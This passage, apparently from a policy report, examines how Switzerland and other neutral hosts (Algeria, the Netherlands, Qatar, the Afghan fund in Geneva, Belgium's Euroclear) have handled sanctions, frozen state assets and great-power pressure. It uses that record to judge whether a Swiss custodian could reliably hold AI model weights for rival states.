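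Under rules like these, a Swiss custodian holding a model for a listed state body would probably have to stop serving it the same day, because a model is an intangible asset. The custodian would have to report the deposit to SECO, and its staff could go to prison for secretly keeping the service running. Article 7 of the Embargo Act lets Swiss officials share data with foreign authorities about frozen assets and about the nature, purpose and recipients of goods. The foreign state must be enforcing the sanctions too, offer the same help in return and use the data only for purposes consistent with the Act. The weights would stay in place, but a rival government could learn what the custodian held and for whom.

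The ordinance already restricts technology as well as money. Since August 2023 it has banned the sale or licensing to anyone in Russia of intellectual property and trade secrets connected with dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The same transfers to Ukraine need a permit. SECO's 4 March announcement, *Ukraine* (2022), promised to treat both countries equally where dual-use goods were meant for military purposes. The law of neutrality thus still shaped the rules on military goods after Switzerland had adopted the EU's financial sanctions.

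The Embargo Act also allows the state to take ownership of frozen property. Under Article 13, property subject to sanctions goes to the Confederation if its continued lawful use "is not guaranteed", even if nobody has committed a crime. The government has refused calls to confiscate the Russian assets, but the wording is uncomfortably broad for a depositor of AI models, because somebody could argue that nobody can ever guarantee the lawful use of a powerful model.

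### How much Switzerland froze

Some of the assets belong to listed people and companies, and the rest belong to the Russian central bank, which is part of the Russian state. SECO says that it has "immobilised" the central bank's reserves, because any transaction connected with managing them has been illegal since 25 March 2022. Holders had to report these reserves by 12 April 2023, and SECO published the total in *CHF 7.4 billion of Russian central bank assets held in Switzerland*.

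Daniel Aeby, SECO's head of sanctions, gave the latest figures at a law conference in Geneva on 24 November 2026. Report's *Switzerland's frozen Russian asset haul climbs above $10B* (2026), citing Bloomberg, puts the private assets at 8.5 billion francs and the central bank's at 6.8 billion. By then the freeze applied to about 2,790 people and organisations, because Switzerland had adopted the EU's twentieth package in August. In June the frozen assets also included 14 properties, luxury cars, works of art and musical instruments, according to Fakti.bg's *The amount of frozen Russian assets in Switzerland has tripled*. That headline is wrong, because the total had risen by about 15 per cent in a year.

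| Owner and period | Change in billions of francs | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Listed people and companies, December 2022 to December 2023 | 7.5 to 5.8 | Russia-related securities lost value under the sanctions |
| Listed people and companies, December 2023 to April 2025 | 5.8 to 7.4 | SECO learned of more assets and froze them |
| Listed people and companies, April 2025 to November 2026 | 7.4 to 8.5 | More freezes and a higher gold price |
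| Central bank, April 2023 to April 2025 | 7.4 to 7.45 | Little change |
| Central bank, April 2025 to November 2026 | 7.45 to 6.8 | The currencies in its reserves fell |

The fall in 2023 came from losses in the value of the assets, not from a release of money. SECO's *Ukraine*, which announced that year's figures, attributes the loss mainly to Russian securities, partly offset by gains of 280 million francs on other holdings. Owners cannot sell frozen shares when the price falls, so a freeze can destroy some of the value that it nominally preserves for them.

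The rise by April 2025 came largely from enforcement. That spring, Swissinfo reported that SECO had provisionally frozen 1.65 billion francs in connection with a criminal inquiry into suspected sanctions breaches. The total grew by almost exactly that amount, so this one case may account for most of the increase. Suspected evasion cases reported to SECO have also risen, from 600 in the spring of 2025 to more than 870.

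For a state thinking of depositing an AI model in a neutral country, the Russian central bank's 6.8 billion francs are a closer comparison than the oligarchs' accounts. The money is state property that Russia placed in Switzerland, and the Swiss government blocked it within weeks of the invasion. Russia can't use these reserves during the war, when it would most want them.

### Complaints from both sides

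American and other G7 officials complained that Switzerland was not searching hard enough for Russian money. The figures give some support to the complaint. The Swiss Bankers Association had estimated total Russian wealth in Swiss banks at 150 to 200 billion francs, and the 7.5 billion frozen by late 2022 was at most five per cent of that. Swiss banks had reported 46.1 billion francs of deposits held by Russians by June 2022, according to SECO's announcement of 1 December, *Ukraine* (2022). Bloomberg's *Swiss Frozen Russian Asset Tally Jumps to $8.4 Billion* noted in April 2025 that Switzerland had faced the criticism for some time.

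Swiss officials replied that most Russians were not under sanctions. Bollinger pointed out in December 2022 that the list contained just under 900 people. He also claimed that Switzerland had frozen more than any other country, but the only figure he gave for comparison was 500 million francs in the Netherlands, and other countries had published no figures. According to the Russian news agency TASS, SECO added that the frozen total does not directly measure how well a country enforces sanctions. By 2025 officials also said it had become harder to link accounts clearly to people on the list.

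These replies are partly fair. A large estimate of Russian wealth does not show how much of it belongs to listed people, and the critics could not know that either. But the figures jumped once SECO looked further, which suggests there was more to find in the first three years.

Russia declared that Switzerland was no longer neutral and refused to accept it as a mediator, or as the protecting power that would have represented Ukrainian interests in Russia. Cassis had warned on 25 February that following the EU would damage Switzerland's diplomatic role.

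The government answered that the sanctions were compatible with neutrality, and Cassis argued that "playing into the hands of an aggressor is not neutral". The government has the stronger legal argument, but Russia had stopped believing in Swiss neutrality, or at least found it useful to say that it had. This loss of trust would matter for a custodian that serves rival states even if the government's legal position were perfect.

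### The neutrality initiative

The sanctions prompted a campaign to write stricter neutrality into the Swiss constitution. The group Pro Switzerland and members of the Swiss People's Party (SVP) launched a popular initiative, a proposal that goes to a national vote if enough citizens sign it. It would have made neutrality "perpetual and armed", banned cooperation with military alliances unless Switzerland was under attack or about to be, and barred sanctions against states at war. The Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative* lists two exceptions to the sanctions ban, for UN sanctions and for measures against evasion. The initiative would therefore have made the policy of 24 February 2022 permanent, leaving banks free to serve their existing Russian clients and obliging them only to prevent evasion.

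Supporters of the proposal said Switzerland was abandoning its neutrality "piece by piece" by adopting EU sanctions and moving closer to NATO. Christoph Blocher, a billionaire and former SVP leader, spent two million francs on the campaign. He told voters that Switzerland had avoided war for 200 years because it was permanently armed and neutral, and that Russia now saw it as a party to the conflict, according to The Straits Times' *Swiss voters reject bid to enshrine stricter neutrality by big margin*. Moscow urged a yes vote, which probably did not help him.

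Opponents argued that the government should be free to respond to each war on its facts. Sibel Arslan of the Greens said that the SVP wanted Switzerland to isolate itself and avoid its responsibilities when others trampled on international law. The National Council rejected the initiative by 128 votes to 60, as Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament rejects neutrality initiative* reported. It also voted 109 to 77 against a counter-proposal from the Council of States, which wanted to write permanent armed neutrality into the constitution without changing the rules on sanctions.

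On 27 September 2026, 70.15 per cent of voters and every canton rejected the initiative for tighter neutrality rules. Cassis called the result "not a vote against neutrality". Before the vote, Fabio Wasserfallen, a political scientist at the University of Bern, said that the Swiss like neutrality, approve of how the government applies it and generally support the sanctions on Russia (The Korea Times, *Swiss voters reject tighter neutrality rules that would have curbed NATO cooperation*). According to Swissinfo's analysis, doubts about the backers' motives also hurt the initiative.

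### What the vote means for a depositor

Depositors now know that Switzerland won't bind itself to strict neutrality, at least for some years. The SVP has no plans for another attempt, although one of its members of parliament, Lukas Reimann, said that tougher sanctions could make the party act again. The Federal Council decides case by case and can reverse its position over a weekend.

A yes vote would have given the depositor only limited protection. The ban on sanctions would have covered only states at war, so a state that a great power had cut off from AI models in peacetime would have gained nothing from it. UN sanctions would still have applied. The initiative also didn't deal with disclosure, so it would not have stopped Switzerland from handing over a copy of the weights.

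Voters backed sanctions against a country that had invaded its neighbour, which is poor evidence of what they would accept against a state that had done nothing comparable. In that case the government's freedom to decide could help a depositor, since the Embargo Act doesn't oblige Switzerland to copy a trading partner's sanctions. In a war, the outcome would depend heavily on whom the Swiss public blamed for starting it, so a state that expects to need its model during a war can't safely assume that the Swiss will take its side.

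## What has Switzerland refused, and how long did the refusals last?

Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions over the war in Ukraine within four days, but it refused other requests arising from the war. It stopped its arms customers from passing Swiss weapons to Ukraine. It also declined to confiscate the Russian assets it had frozen or to take part in the G7's joint search for more. In 1983 it seized a company's papers to keep them from an American court, and in 2026 it refused American military flights during the war with Iran.

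### Ammunition for Ukraine

Until the recent reform, Article 18 of the War Materiel Act generally required a foreign government that bought Swiss arms to sign a declaration that it would not re-export them. A buyer that later wanted to give the arms away had to ask the Swiss government for permission. The article's old wording appears in the Swiss Parliament's *Kriegsmaterialgesetz (Aufnahme einer Abweichungskompetenz für den Bundesrat)* (2025).

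In 2022, Germany asked Switzerland for permission to send Ukraine about 12,400 Swiss-made rounds for the Gepard, an anti-aircraft tank, and Denmark asked to send 22 Piranha III armoured vehicles. Switzerland refused both, and according to ynet's *במשאל עם, אחרי כ-200 שנות ניטרליות* it also rejected similar requests from Spain and the Netherlands.

The government cited both Swiss and international law. Article 22a of the War Materiel Act barred all arms exports to a country involved in an armed conflict, even if the goods had nothing to do with the fighting. The international rule is narrower and only requires a state that restricts private arms sales to treat both sides alike, and only for goods that matter to the war, according to the foreign ministry's *Neutralität und Ausfuhr von Kriegsmaterial* (EDA, 2026). Switzerland did not allow arms sales to Russia, so it could not allow them to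 Ukraine. In theory it could have allowed sales to both, but that was politically unthinkable. The ministry says the duty of equal treatment also applies when Switzerland decides whether a customer may pass arms on.

Lawyers disagree about how far the duty extends. Astrid Epiney of the University of Fribourg told SRF's *Was ist mit dem Neutralitätsrecht genau gemeint?* that it covers only war materiel in the narrow sense. On that reading, Switzerland still could not send Ukraine ammunition, but it could send protective vests and drones, which Swiss law classes as "special military goods". The former senator René Rhinow complained that the government applied neutrality "like a tax law".

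The government had followed its stricter reading and banned these other goods for Ukraine under emergency powers that expire after four years. It tried to put the ban into ordinary law, but failed because critics thought the ban went too far. The Federal Council lifted the special rules for Ukraine on 20 August 2026, according to the law firm Schellenberg Wittmer (2026). SECO told SRF that goods firms could not export to Ukraine before would remain barred under the ordinary export laws, so little changed in practice.

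Swiss ammunition has reportedly reached both sides of the war in Ukraine despite export controls. The Swiss Times' *More caution when exporting weapons to a private company* (2024) reports that SECO investigated a case in which 645,000 Swiss rounds of sniper ammunition allegedly reached Ukraine through a Polish company in July 2023. SECO now requires a written declaration from private recipients too. In November 2026 a Swiss newspaper found that Russia had obtained at least 110,000 Swiss precision rounds since the invasion, although Switzerland has banned such sales since 2014 (The Insider, 2026). Re-export bans are hard to enforce abroad, and one on model weights would probably be harder to enforce because weights are much easier to copy than cartridges.

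The arms vetoes should worry a state that relies on a custodian. Germany had paid for its ammunition and stored it in its own depots, but it still needed Swiss consent to give it to a country under attack.

### Lost orders and a new law

Germany got around the veto when the arms maker Rheinmetall set up a new production line for Gepard ammunition there, and the first rounds left it in 2023. Other customers began to avoid Swiss suppliers because they feared that Switzerland would withhold ammunition and spare parts if they were at war. If several NATO states had entered a war together, Article 22a would have stopped Swiss deliveries to all of them. The industry association Swissmem calls this the "NATO blocker".

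The damage is hard to measure. Brigitte Haeberli-Koller, a senator from the Centre party, said in December 2025 that "our neighbouring countries no longer buy from us", according to ThePrint. But The Straits Times' *Neutral Switzerland narrowly backs easing arms export rules* reported that Swiss arms exports, after falling for two years, rose by 43 per cent in 2025 to 948.2 million francs, mainly because of deliveries to Germany. The industry was therefore not collapsing when Parliament acted, though orders from neighbouring countries may still have been falling, since deliveries often follow orders by years.

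In June 2024 a National Council committee backed a bill to allow re-exports of war material to Ukraine under conditions, with the chair breaking a 10–10 tie, according to Swissinfo's *Kommission für Kriegsmaterial-Wiederexporte an Ukraine mit Auflagen*. But the law that Parliament finally passed on 19 December 2025 was meant to help the arms industry and did not mention Ukraine.

The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Bundesgesetz über das Kriegsmaterial* (2026) loosens the rules on exporting war material. Previously, the government automatically refused exports when the buyer was at war. For a list of favoured countries, it must now approve them unless exceptional circumstances exist and Swiss foreign, neutrality or security interests require a refusal. The new Article 18 ends the general duty to sign a re-export declaration, though the Federal Council can demand one for similar reasons.

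For countries not on the list, the new Article 22b lets the Federal Council depart from the licensing criteria in exceptional circumstances. The Council must tell Parliament's security committees within 24 hours if it does so in a single case. If it does so by ordinance, the ordinance can last up to four years, and the Council can extend it once.

The list has 36 countries, including all EU members, Britain and the United States, but not Israel or Ukraine. It is an annex to a government ordinance, so the Federal Council can change it without a vote. In 2026 the Council added the remaining EU and EFTA states from 1 July, according to its *Export control exemptions to apply to all EU and EFTA states* (2026).

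Left-wing parties and about 20 organisations, including Amnesty International, forced a referendum on the new arms export law with 58,767 valid signatures. They argued that Swiss weapons would end up in wars without any control. On 29 November 2026, 54.3 per cent of voters approved the law on a turnout of 48 per cent. According to cash.ch's *Stimmvolk sagt Ja zu neuen Waffenexportregeln*, five cantons voted against it, including Geneva, where many international organisations are based.

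Supporters of the Swiss People's Party probably helped decide the vote. Their party had campaigned for strict neutrality only two months earlier, but most of them voted to relax the arms rules. The pollster Urs Bieri concluded that even they do not regard neutrality as untouchable. He thought security of supply was the strongest argument, along with jobs and technical skills.

### Can Swiss arms now reach Ukraine through another country?

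Two press reports of the vote contradict each other, and both make claims that are too broad. Fakti.bg (2026) wrote that the change allows neither direct nor indirect deliveries to Ukraine, while Deutschlandfunk (2026) wrote that buyers would no longer need Swiss consent to pass weapons on.

Direct exports to Ukraine stay banned. Ukraine is not on the list. Article 22b lets the Federal Council depart from the Swiss licensing criteria, but the Council must still respect international law, including the duty to treat Russia and Ukraine equally.

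Whether a buyer can transfer Swiss arms to another country depends on what it signed. If Germany bought ammunition in 2015 and signed a declaration promising not to re-export it, that promise is still binding, and Switzerland can block a transfer, as it did in 2022. If Germany buys more under the new law and the Federal Council doesn't ask for a declaration, Germany can later send that ammunition to Ukraine without Swiss permission. SECO, part of the economics ministry, gave the same explanation, according to The Insider.

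The government can still prevent this by demanding a declaration whenever it expects arms to go on to a country at war. In a briefing written while Parliament was still debating the bill, the Social Democrats predicted that the Federal Council would keep refusing re-exports to Ukraine, because it had so far ruled them out on grounds of neutrality policy (SP Schweiz, 2025). They are probably right about sales that are obviously meant for Ukraine, but the prediction is less likely to hold for arms that a buyer wants for its own army and gives away years later.

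Swiss components can reach Ukraine more easily, inside foreign weapons, because the new law generally waives the declaration for parts that go into an international supply chain. The government had already relaxed the rules on parts in 2022, according to Mondaq's *Switzerland Lifts Neutrality-Based Sanctions Against The Ukraine* (2026). Little will change soon, because the old stocks remain restricted and the Federal Council still has to bring the law into force. Swiss arms could reach Ukraine legally in later years if the war or its aftermath lasts that long.

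### American flights and arms in the Iran war

The war between the United States, Israel and Iran tested whether Switzerland would apply the same rules to a great power. Switzerland did refuse American requests, but the refusals were limited.

The war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The Swiss government at first called it a conflict. According to Bluewin, it declared on 13 March that the fighting was long and intense enough to count as a war, so the law of neutrality now applied. The next day it rejected two American requests for reconnaissance flights over Switzerland but approved a maintenance flight and two transport flights, according to *Switzerland refuses US overflights linked to Middle East war* in The Straits Times.

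The civil aviation office refused six more American requests out of the eleven it received between 5 and 23 March. It approved four and the United States withdrew one, according to Swissinfo's *Neutral Switzerland denies airspace for US military flights to Iran* (2026). Regular American state flights could continue under an annual licence that excluded support for the war.

On 20 March the Swiss Federal Council announced in *Iran conflict* (2026) that Article 22a barred it from authorising new arms exports to the United States while the conflict lasted. Existing licences remained valid because officials judged the goods irrelevant to the war, and a group of experts was to keep checking them.

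The parties agreed a ceasefire on 8 April, according to the FDFA's *Situation in the Middle East* (2026), but the halt on arms licences lasted much longer. According to ynet, SECO said around the time of the November vote that it had approved no new permanent arms exports to the United States since 28 February, about nine months earlier. Under the revised law, the government could approve such sales again if they gave the United States no military advantage against Iran. American firms that use Swiss parts in weapons for European customers would benefit first.

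Even a binding rule of neutrality leaves the government considerable discretion, because it decides when a war has begun and ended. In 2026 it took two weeks to determine that a war had begun. In 2003 it ended its neutrality measures over Iraq on 16 April, less than a month after the invasion. According to the EDA's account of that decision, the neutral state itself judges whether a conflict has ended.

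Refusing was risky because Switzerland was negotiating a trade agreement with Washington, as Swissinfo's *Swiss neutrality* pointed out. Trump had threatened Spain with trade measures for refusing the use of its bases. But the Swiss refusals meant little more than a detour for the American military, since only one of the direct routes to Iran crosses part of Switzerland. The United States also needed Swiss diplomats to carry messages to Iran. It gave forced labour, not the overflights, as the reason for its July tariff.

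### Confiscating frozen Russian assets

At an international conference in Lugano in July 2022, Ukraine's government called for Russian assets to be used to pay for reconstruction, not just frozen. The Federal Council asked a working group led by the Federal Office of Justice whether Switzerland could confiscate the private assets.

The group concluded, in findings the government published in February 2023, that taking lawfully acquired private property without compensation would breach the Swiss constitution and the country's international commitments. The constitution guarantees ownership, and the state must pay full compensation when it expropriates property. Switzerland can confiscate criminal proceeds, but being on a sanctions list does not prove that a person's money came from crime. In 2022 it began proceedings to confiscate more than 100 million francs from an ally of Ukraine's former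 president Viktor Yanukovych under a special law on assets of illicit origin.

The finding has held for almost four years, but it is a legal opinion rather than a court ruling, and judges could not strike down a confiscation law if Parliament passed one. Article 190 of the constitution, under which the UBS clients lost in 2010, covers federal statutes as well as treaties. The opinion has lasted mainly because few people in Switzerland want such a law. Banks that manage foreigners' money have an interest in protecting property, and the EU has also stopped short of confiscating outright the private assets it has frozen.

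The opinion covered only private assets, leaving open what Switzerland might do with the Russian central bank's reserves. Belgium, which holds far more of those reserves, has resisted pressure to use them.

### The G7 task force

In March 2022 the G7 states, the EU and Australia set up the "Russian Elites, Proxies and Oligarchs" (REPO) task force to find and freeze Russian assets together. Switzerland did not join. In March 2023 Scott Miller, the American ambassador, said Switzerland could freeze another 50 to 100 billion francs. The next month the G7 ambassadors in Bern wrote to the Federal Council, urging it to join the task force.

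The Swiss government argued that joining would add little because SECO already worked directly with the authorities of the member states. It did not claim that neutrality forbade joining, and no law prevented it. The National Council voted against joining in April 2024.

The G7 states did not punish Switzerland for staying out. They could already obtain much of what they wanted through ordinary requests between authorities. American interest also faded, and in February 2025 the US Justice Department closed its unit for pursuing oligarchs' assets. By then the pressure on Switzerland to join had probably ended, and it had still not joined.

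### Marc Rich's papers

Long before the UBS case, Switzerland had used its police to keep documents from an American court. Marc Rich was a commodity trader whose main company was based in Zug. In 1982 a New York grand jury investigating his companies for tax evasion demanded papers from Zug, and the company refused. A federal judge, Leonard Sand, held it in contempt, and from the summer of 1983 it had to pay 50,000 dollars a day until it complied.

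In August 1983 the company agreed to hand over the papers. Swiss authorities seized them in Zug before they could leave the country. They relied on Article 273 of the Criminal Code, which forbids anyone to pass business secrets to foreign authorities. The Swiss government told the Americans to request the papers under the two countries' treaty on legal assistance in criminal cases.

The seizure worked, but the fines continued because the judge did not accept Swiss law as an excuse. The fines reached about 21 million dollars before the companies pleaded guilty in October 1984 and paid well over 100 million more. Rich lived in Switzerland, which refused to extradite him, and he never stood trial. President Clinton pardoned him in January 2001.

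In 2009 the Federal Council prepared a similar seizure to stop UBS from obeying the court in Miami. The Rich case shows that this threat was credible. The Swiss government could be firm in that case because a trading company in Zug could pay 50,000 dollars a day without endangering the Swiss economy, and the government itself paid nothing. In February 2009, by contrast, the Americans could threaten a bank that Switzerland could not let fail.

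### Why some refusals lasted longer than others

| What Switzerland refused | Ground | How the refused side could hit back | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Rich's papers, 1983 | Criminal Code | Daily fines on the company | Company settled in 1984 |
| Arms for Ukraine through other states, from 2022 | War Materiel Act and law of neutrality | Buying arms elsewhere | Old stocks still barred, rules eased for new sales |
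| Membership of the G7 task force | Policy | Mainly public criticism | Still outside when the National Council voted in 2024 |
| Confiscation of lawful private assets, 2023 | Constitution | Mainly public criticism | Still refused |
| American war flights, March 2026 | Law of neutrality | Tariffs | Ceasefire on 8 April |
| New arms licences for the United States, from February 2026 | War Materiel Act | Tariffs, or buying elsewhere | Still refused, but the new law allows exceptions |

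A binding rule did not guarantee a longer refusal. The decision on the task force was only a policy and survived, whereas Parliament rewrote the War Materiel Act less than four years after the first veto on arms for Ukraine. The arms buyers had an unusually easy way to retaliate, since they could place their next order in another country without threats or sanctions. Swiss arms firms then argued the buyers' case at home, but nobody in Switzerland with similar influence wanted the government to confiscate Russian property.

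Parliament could relax its own ban on arming countries at war, but not the international duty to treat both sides equally, which the foreign ministry says still applies whatever Parliament or the voters decide. This is why the reform helped Germany and the United States much more than Ukraine. Switzerland could escape the duty by renouncing its neutrality, but that would be a far greater step than amending an export law.

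These refusals are weaker evidence of how Switzerland would respond to a great power that badly wants something. The United States could have punished Switzerland over the Iran flights, but the flights were hardly worth a trade dispute. Marc Rich's papers mattered more to American prosecutors, but the prosecutors could get most of what they wanted by fining his companies. No case in the table combines a demand of the highest importance to Washington with a threat to Switzerland's economy, as the UBS case did in February 2009.

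## Have other hosts of disputed assets held out better?

Algeria, the Netherlands, Qatar and Belgium have each held money disputed by hostile governments, and Switzerland has done so again since 2022 through a foundation in Geneva. Algeria and the Netherlands never had to choose a side, because in 1981 both the United States and Iran wanted the arrangement to work. Qatar blocked its deposit within weeks of an American request. Belgium made the clearest refusal in 2025, when it stopped its own allies from lending Russia's reserves to Ukraine, although it still denied Russia the money.

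### Algeria and the American hostages

In November 1979 Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran, and the United States froze Iran's assets. Fourteen months later Iran was ready to free the last 52 hostages if it got its money back, but neither government would go first because the other might not keep its side of the deal.

Algeria, which was carrying messages between the United States and Iran, offered an escrow. Under the *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981), the United States would send the disputed assets to an account in the name of Algeria's central bank, held at a central bank that both sides accepted. The Algerian government only had to certify that the 52 Americans had safely left Iran, and its central bank would then order the money transferred immediately.

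Until that moment either side could back out on 72 hours' notice. If Iran gave notice, the money returned to the United States. If the United States gave notice but the hostages left within the 72 hours, the money was still released, so the Americans couldn't cancel the deal while the hostages were on their way out.

The United States moved 7.955 billion dollars from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the foreign branches of American banks, according to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1986), the court in The Hague that the accords created to settle claims between the two countries. The money went to the Bank of England. The hostages flew out on 20 January 1981, and Algeria certified their departure. Iran received roughly 2.9 billion of the money. According to the Tribunal, 3.667 billion went back to the Federal Reserve to repay loans that groups of banks had made to Iran. About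 1.4 billion stayed in London against other disputed debts.

The escrow did what both governments wanted, but it was an easy test for the host. It lasted about a day, and Algeria had to certify a fact that anyone could check. A custodian of AI models would have to judge whether a supplier had broken the agreement, and the supplier would probably dispute that judgment.

### The Dutch account that Iran stopped refilling

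The same accords set up a second deposit that lasted much longer. The United States had agreed to end American lawsuits against Iran and send the claims to the tribunal, so American claimants needed assurance that Iran would pay if it lost. In August 1981 the United States transferred another 2.038 billion dollars of Iranian money to a Dutch depositary, which put one billion into a "Security Account" and passed the rest to Iran. Iran had to top up the account whenever the balance fell below 500 million, until the tribunal's president certified that Iran had paid every award.

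The account was in the name of Algeria's central bank and existed only to secure and pay the tribunal's awards, according to the treaty text on the Dutch government site Overheid.nl. Both governments had chosen the Dutch central bank for the task, which it carried out through a separate company, N.V. Settlement Bank of the Netherlands. When Algeria accepted the choice, it asked the Dutch government to protect the Algerian central bank in the Netherlands, according to the treaty series Tractatenblad (1981).

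The custodians also limited their legal risk. Anyone suing the Dutch depositary over the agreement had to do so in Amsterdam, and no tribunal ruling could reduce the rights that the agreement gave the depositary or Algeria's central bank.

Iran refilled the account for years. On 5 November 1992, after some large awards, the balance dropped to about 254 million dollars. The depositary notified the parties by telex the same day, but Iran did not restore the minimum, and the United States took the matter to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal the following September. Both sides' arguments are in the tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000).

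Iran argued that the account held enough money because the pending private claims came to no more than 62 million dollars before interest. It also said it had always paid its awards in full. The United States replied that the accords set a fixed minimum regardless of the value of the claims, and that its own counterclaim against Iran brought total claims above 500 million dollars.

The tribunal agreed with the United States on the law and found that Iran had been in breach since 1992. But it declined to order Iran to pay, because it "cannot assume that Iran will remain in non-compliance in the future". This was generous to Iran, which had been in breach for eight years. The practical harm was small, though, since Iran had promised to add money if an award ever required it.

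The Dutch depositary had done its job throughout, and the United States did not blame it for the shortfall, but nobody could make Iran put in more money. A custodian of AI models would have the same difficulty, because models go out of date and it would depend on the supplier for newer versions. If the supplier stopped delivering them, the entitled states might win a ruling but still have only an old model.

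### Qatar and the six billion dollars

South Korean banks held billions of dollars that Iran had earned from oil but could not use because of American sanctions. In September 2023 the United States waived the sanctions so that $6 billion could move through Europe to accounts in Qatar, according to the House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2023). In the same deal, Iran freed five Americans and the United States freed five Iranians. Iran could spend the money only on humanitarian goods such as food and medicine, although its president, Ebrahim Raisi, said it would use the funds "wherever we need it".

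Both sides trusted Qatar as a mediator. The New Arab's *The story of Iran's $6 billion frozen in Qatar, explained amid uncertainty* (2026) adds that South Korea wanted the money off its territory to escape the political pressure. Qatar's central bank supervised the accounts.

On 7 October Hamas, the Palestinian group that Iran backs, attacked Israel. Five days later the deputy US Treasury secretary, Wally Adeyemo, privately told Democratic members of Congress that the United States and Qatar had a "quiet understanding" not to move the money. Chalfant (2023) reported this in *U.S., Qatar agree not to release $6 billion to Iran*, citing a person familiar with his remarks. American officials were still investigating what part Iran had played in the attack. The secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said that Iran had not spent any of the money and that Washington kept the right to freeze it, according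 to the South China Morning Post. Iran's mission to the United Nations denied the report of a block, according to Iran International, but Iran received none of the money.

American officials oversaw every payment from the account, so they could freeze it by approving nothing. Qatar only had to go along and did not need to break the agreement openly. For a state that relied on the deposit, the result was the same as if the host had refused to release it.

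The money was still in Qatar when the Iran war began in February 2026, and Iran then attacked Qatar. On 18 March Iranian strikes hit gas installations around Ras Laffan, and Qatar ordered Iran's military and security attachés to leave within 24 hours, according to Gulf News' *Tehran summons Qatar envoy over sovereignty violation claims* (2026). Iran says it aimed only at American bases in Qatar. Those bases also help explain why Qatar would find it hard to defy Washington over the deposit.

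After the ceasefire the deposit became a bargaining chip. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, announced on 29 June that Qatar would release six billion of the twelve billion dollars he said Iran had there (Business Standard, *Qatar to release $6 bn in frozen assets amid US talks*, 2026). An American official confirmed that Qatar planned to release six billion, but said the money would buy American food for Iranians (Fortune, 2026). The next day the Qatari government corrected both. The foreign ministry's spokesman said that Qatar managed the accounts but did not own the funds, and that any transfer depended on an agreement that Iran and the United States had not reached (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Iran-US Technical Meetings Continue Without High-Level Talks*, 2026).

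This fairly describes a neutral intermediary, and it is also why the money stayed where it was. Both parties had to agree to a payment, and only Iran wanted one. By July, according to The New Arab, American officials were even discussing whether to use some of Iran's frozen assets to compensate Gulf states for war damage.

In October Qatar and Pakistan proposed a compromise in which Iran would receive the interest on the six billion dollars if it accepted unannounced inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, according to Kommersant's *Ирану обещают проценты с замороженных активов в обмен на инспекции МАГАТЭ*. Weiss's *Qatar, Pakistan propose releasing $6 billion to Iran* (2026) put the interest itself at six billion, which can't be right for three years' interest on a deposit of that size. No agreement followed quickly, and on 21 November an Iranian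 deputy foreign minister still listed the release of frozen funds among Tehran's demands (Al-Ahed's *وفد قطري في طهران* (2026)).

More recent reports of Qatari payments are hard to assess. *İran* (Uludağ, 2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, cites confirmation from Tehran that Qatar had paid Iran nearly a billion dollars to prevent attacks on certain targets. An unnamed regional diplomat had denied an earlier British newspaper report of large Qatari transfers, according to Tabnak's *واکنش به خبر جنجالی انتقال پول از قطر به ایران*. Neither the Sputnik report nor Tabnak's connects the alleged payments to the frozen deposit.

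### The Afghan fund in Geneva

When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, Afghanistan's central bank had about seven billion dollars at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and the United States blocked the money. In February 2022 President Biden reserved half of it for the benefit of the Afghan people. The other half stayed in New York, where relatives of people killed on 11 September 2001 were trying to claim it to collect on court judgments against the Taliban.

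In September 2022 the American and Swiss governments announced the Fund for the Afghan People, a Swiss foundation based in Geneva. It keeps the reserved 3.5 billion dollars in an account at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel. The fund may pay for things such as electricity imports, new banknotes or Afghanistan's debts to international lenders.

The board has four trustees. One represents the US government, and another is a Swiss diplomat, Alexandra Baumann. The other two are Afghan economists: Anwar ul-Haq Ahady, who once ran the central bank, and Shah Mehrabi, who sits on its supreme council. The Taliban government has no seat. The board can pay out money only if all four trustees agree.

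By early 2025 the fund had grown to nearly four billion dollars through interest, but it had spent money only on running itself and nothing for the benefit of Afghans. Mehrabi had argued for giving the central bank, which the Taliban still ran, limited monthly sums to support the currency. The US Treasury said the bank must first prove its independence from political interference and its controls against money laundering and terrorist financing.

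The fund has preserved the reserves by keeping them from the Taliban and out of reach of claimants in American courts. It has done much less for the people it is meant to help, and an American official can stop any payment without giving a reason. In January 2025 SIGAR, the US watchdog for Afghan reconstruction, suggested that Congress consider taking the money back into American custody.

The Afghan fund is the closest existing thing to a Swiss custodian for a state in dispute with a great power. But the Swiss government was carrying out an American plan that it had helped to draft, and the Taliban never agreed to the fund. The case is therefore weak evidence of whether Switzerland would stand up for a depositor.

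### Belgium and the Russian reserves

Belgium became the host of Russian reserves without volunteering, because Russia's central bank had bought bonds and other securities through Euroclear, a Brussels company that keeps securities for banks and central banks around the world. Euroclear held most of the Russian bank's assets in the EU when the EU immobilised them in 2022. As the bonds matured, Euroclear received the cash but could not pass it on to Moscow. By 2025 it held roughly 185 billion euros of Russian state assets, mostly cash, out of about 210 billion in the EU.

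Euroclear invests the cash and earned nearly seven billion euros on it in 2024. It owes Russia the principal but no interest, so from 2024 the EU could take most of the profit for Ukraine without formally taking Russian property. The G7 states then lent Ukraine 50 billion dollars, to be repaid from these profits. Belgium went along with this and collects corporation tax on the profits.

In September 2025 the European Commission suggested going much further by having Euroclear lend the cash itself to the EU, which would lend it to Ukraine. Ukraine would repay only if Russia paid reparations. On paper Russia would keep its claim on Euroclear, so the Commission said this was not confiscation. The formal proposal of 3 December aimed to raise 90 billion euros over two years, and Germany and Poland were among its strongest supporters.

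Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, objected that Belgium would bear the risk if the legal theory failed. Russia could bring an arbitration claim under an investment treaty that Belgium and Luxembourg had signed with the Soviet Union in 1989. It could also seize about 16 billion euros that Euroclear's clients had in Russia. The Russian assets at Euroclear were worth about 30% of Belgium's annual output, so losing a case could have been ruinous.

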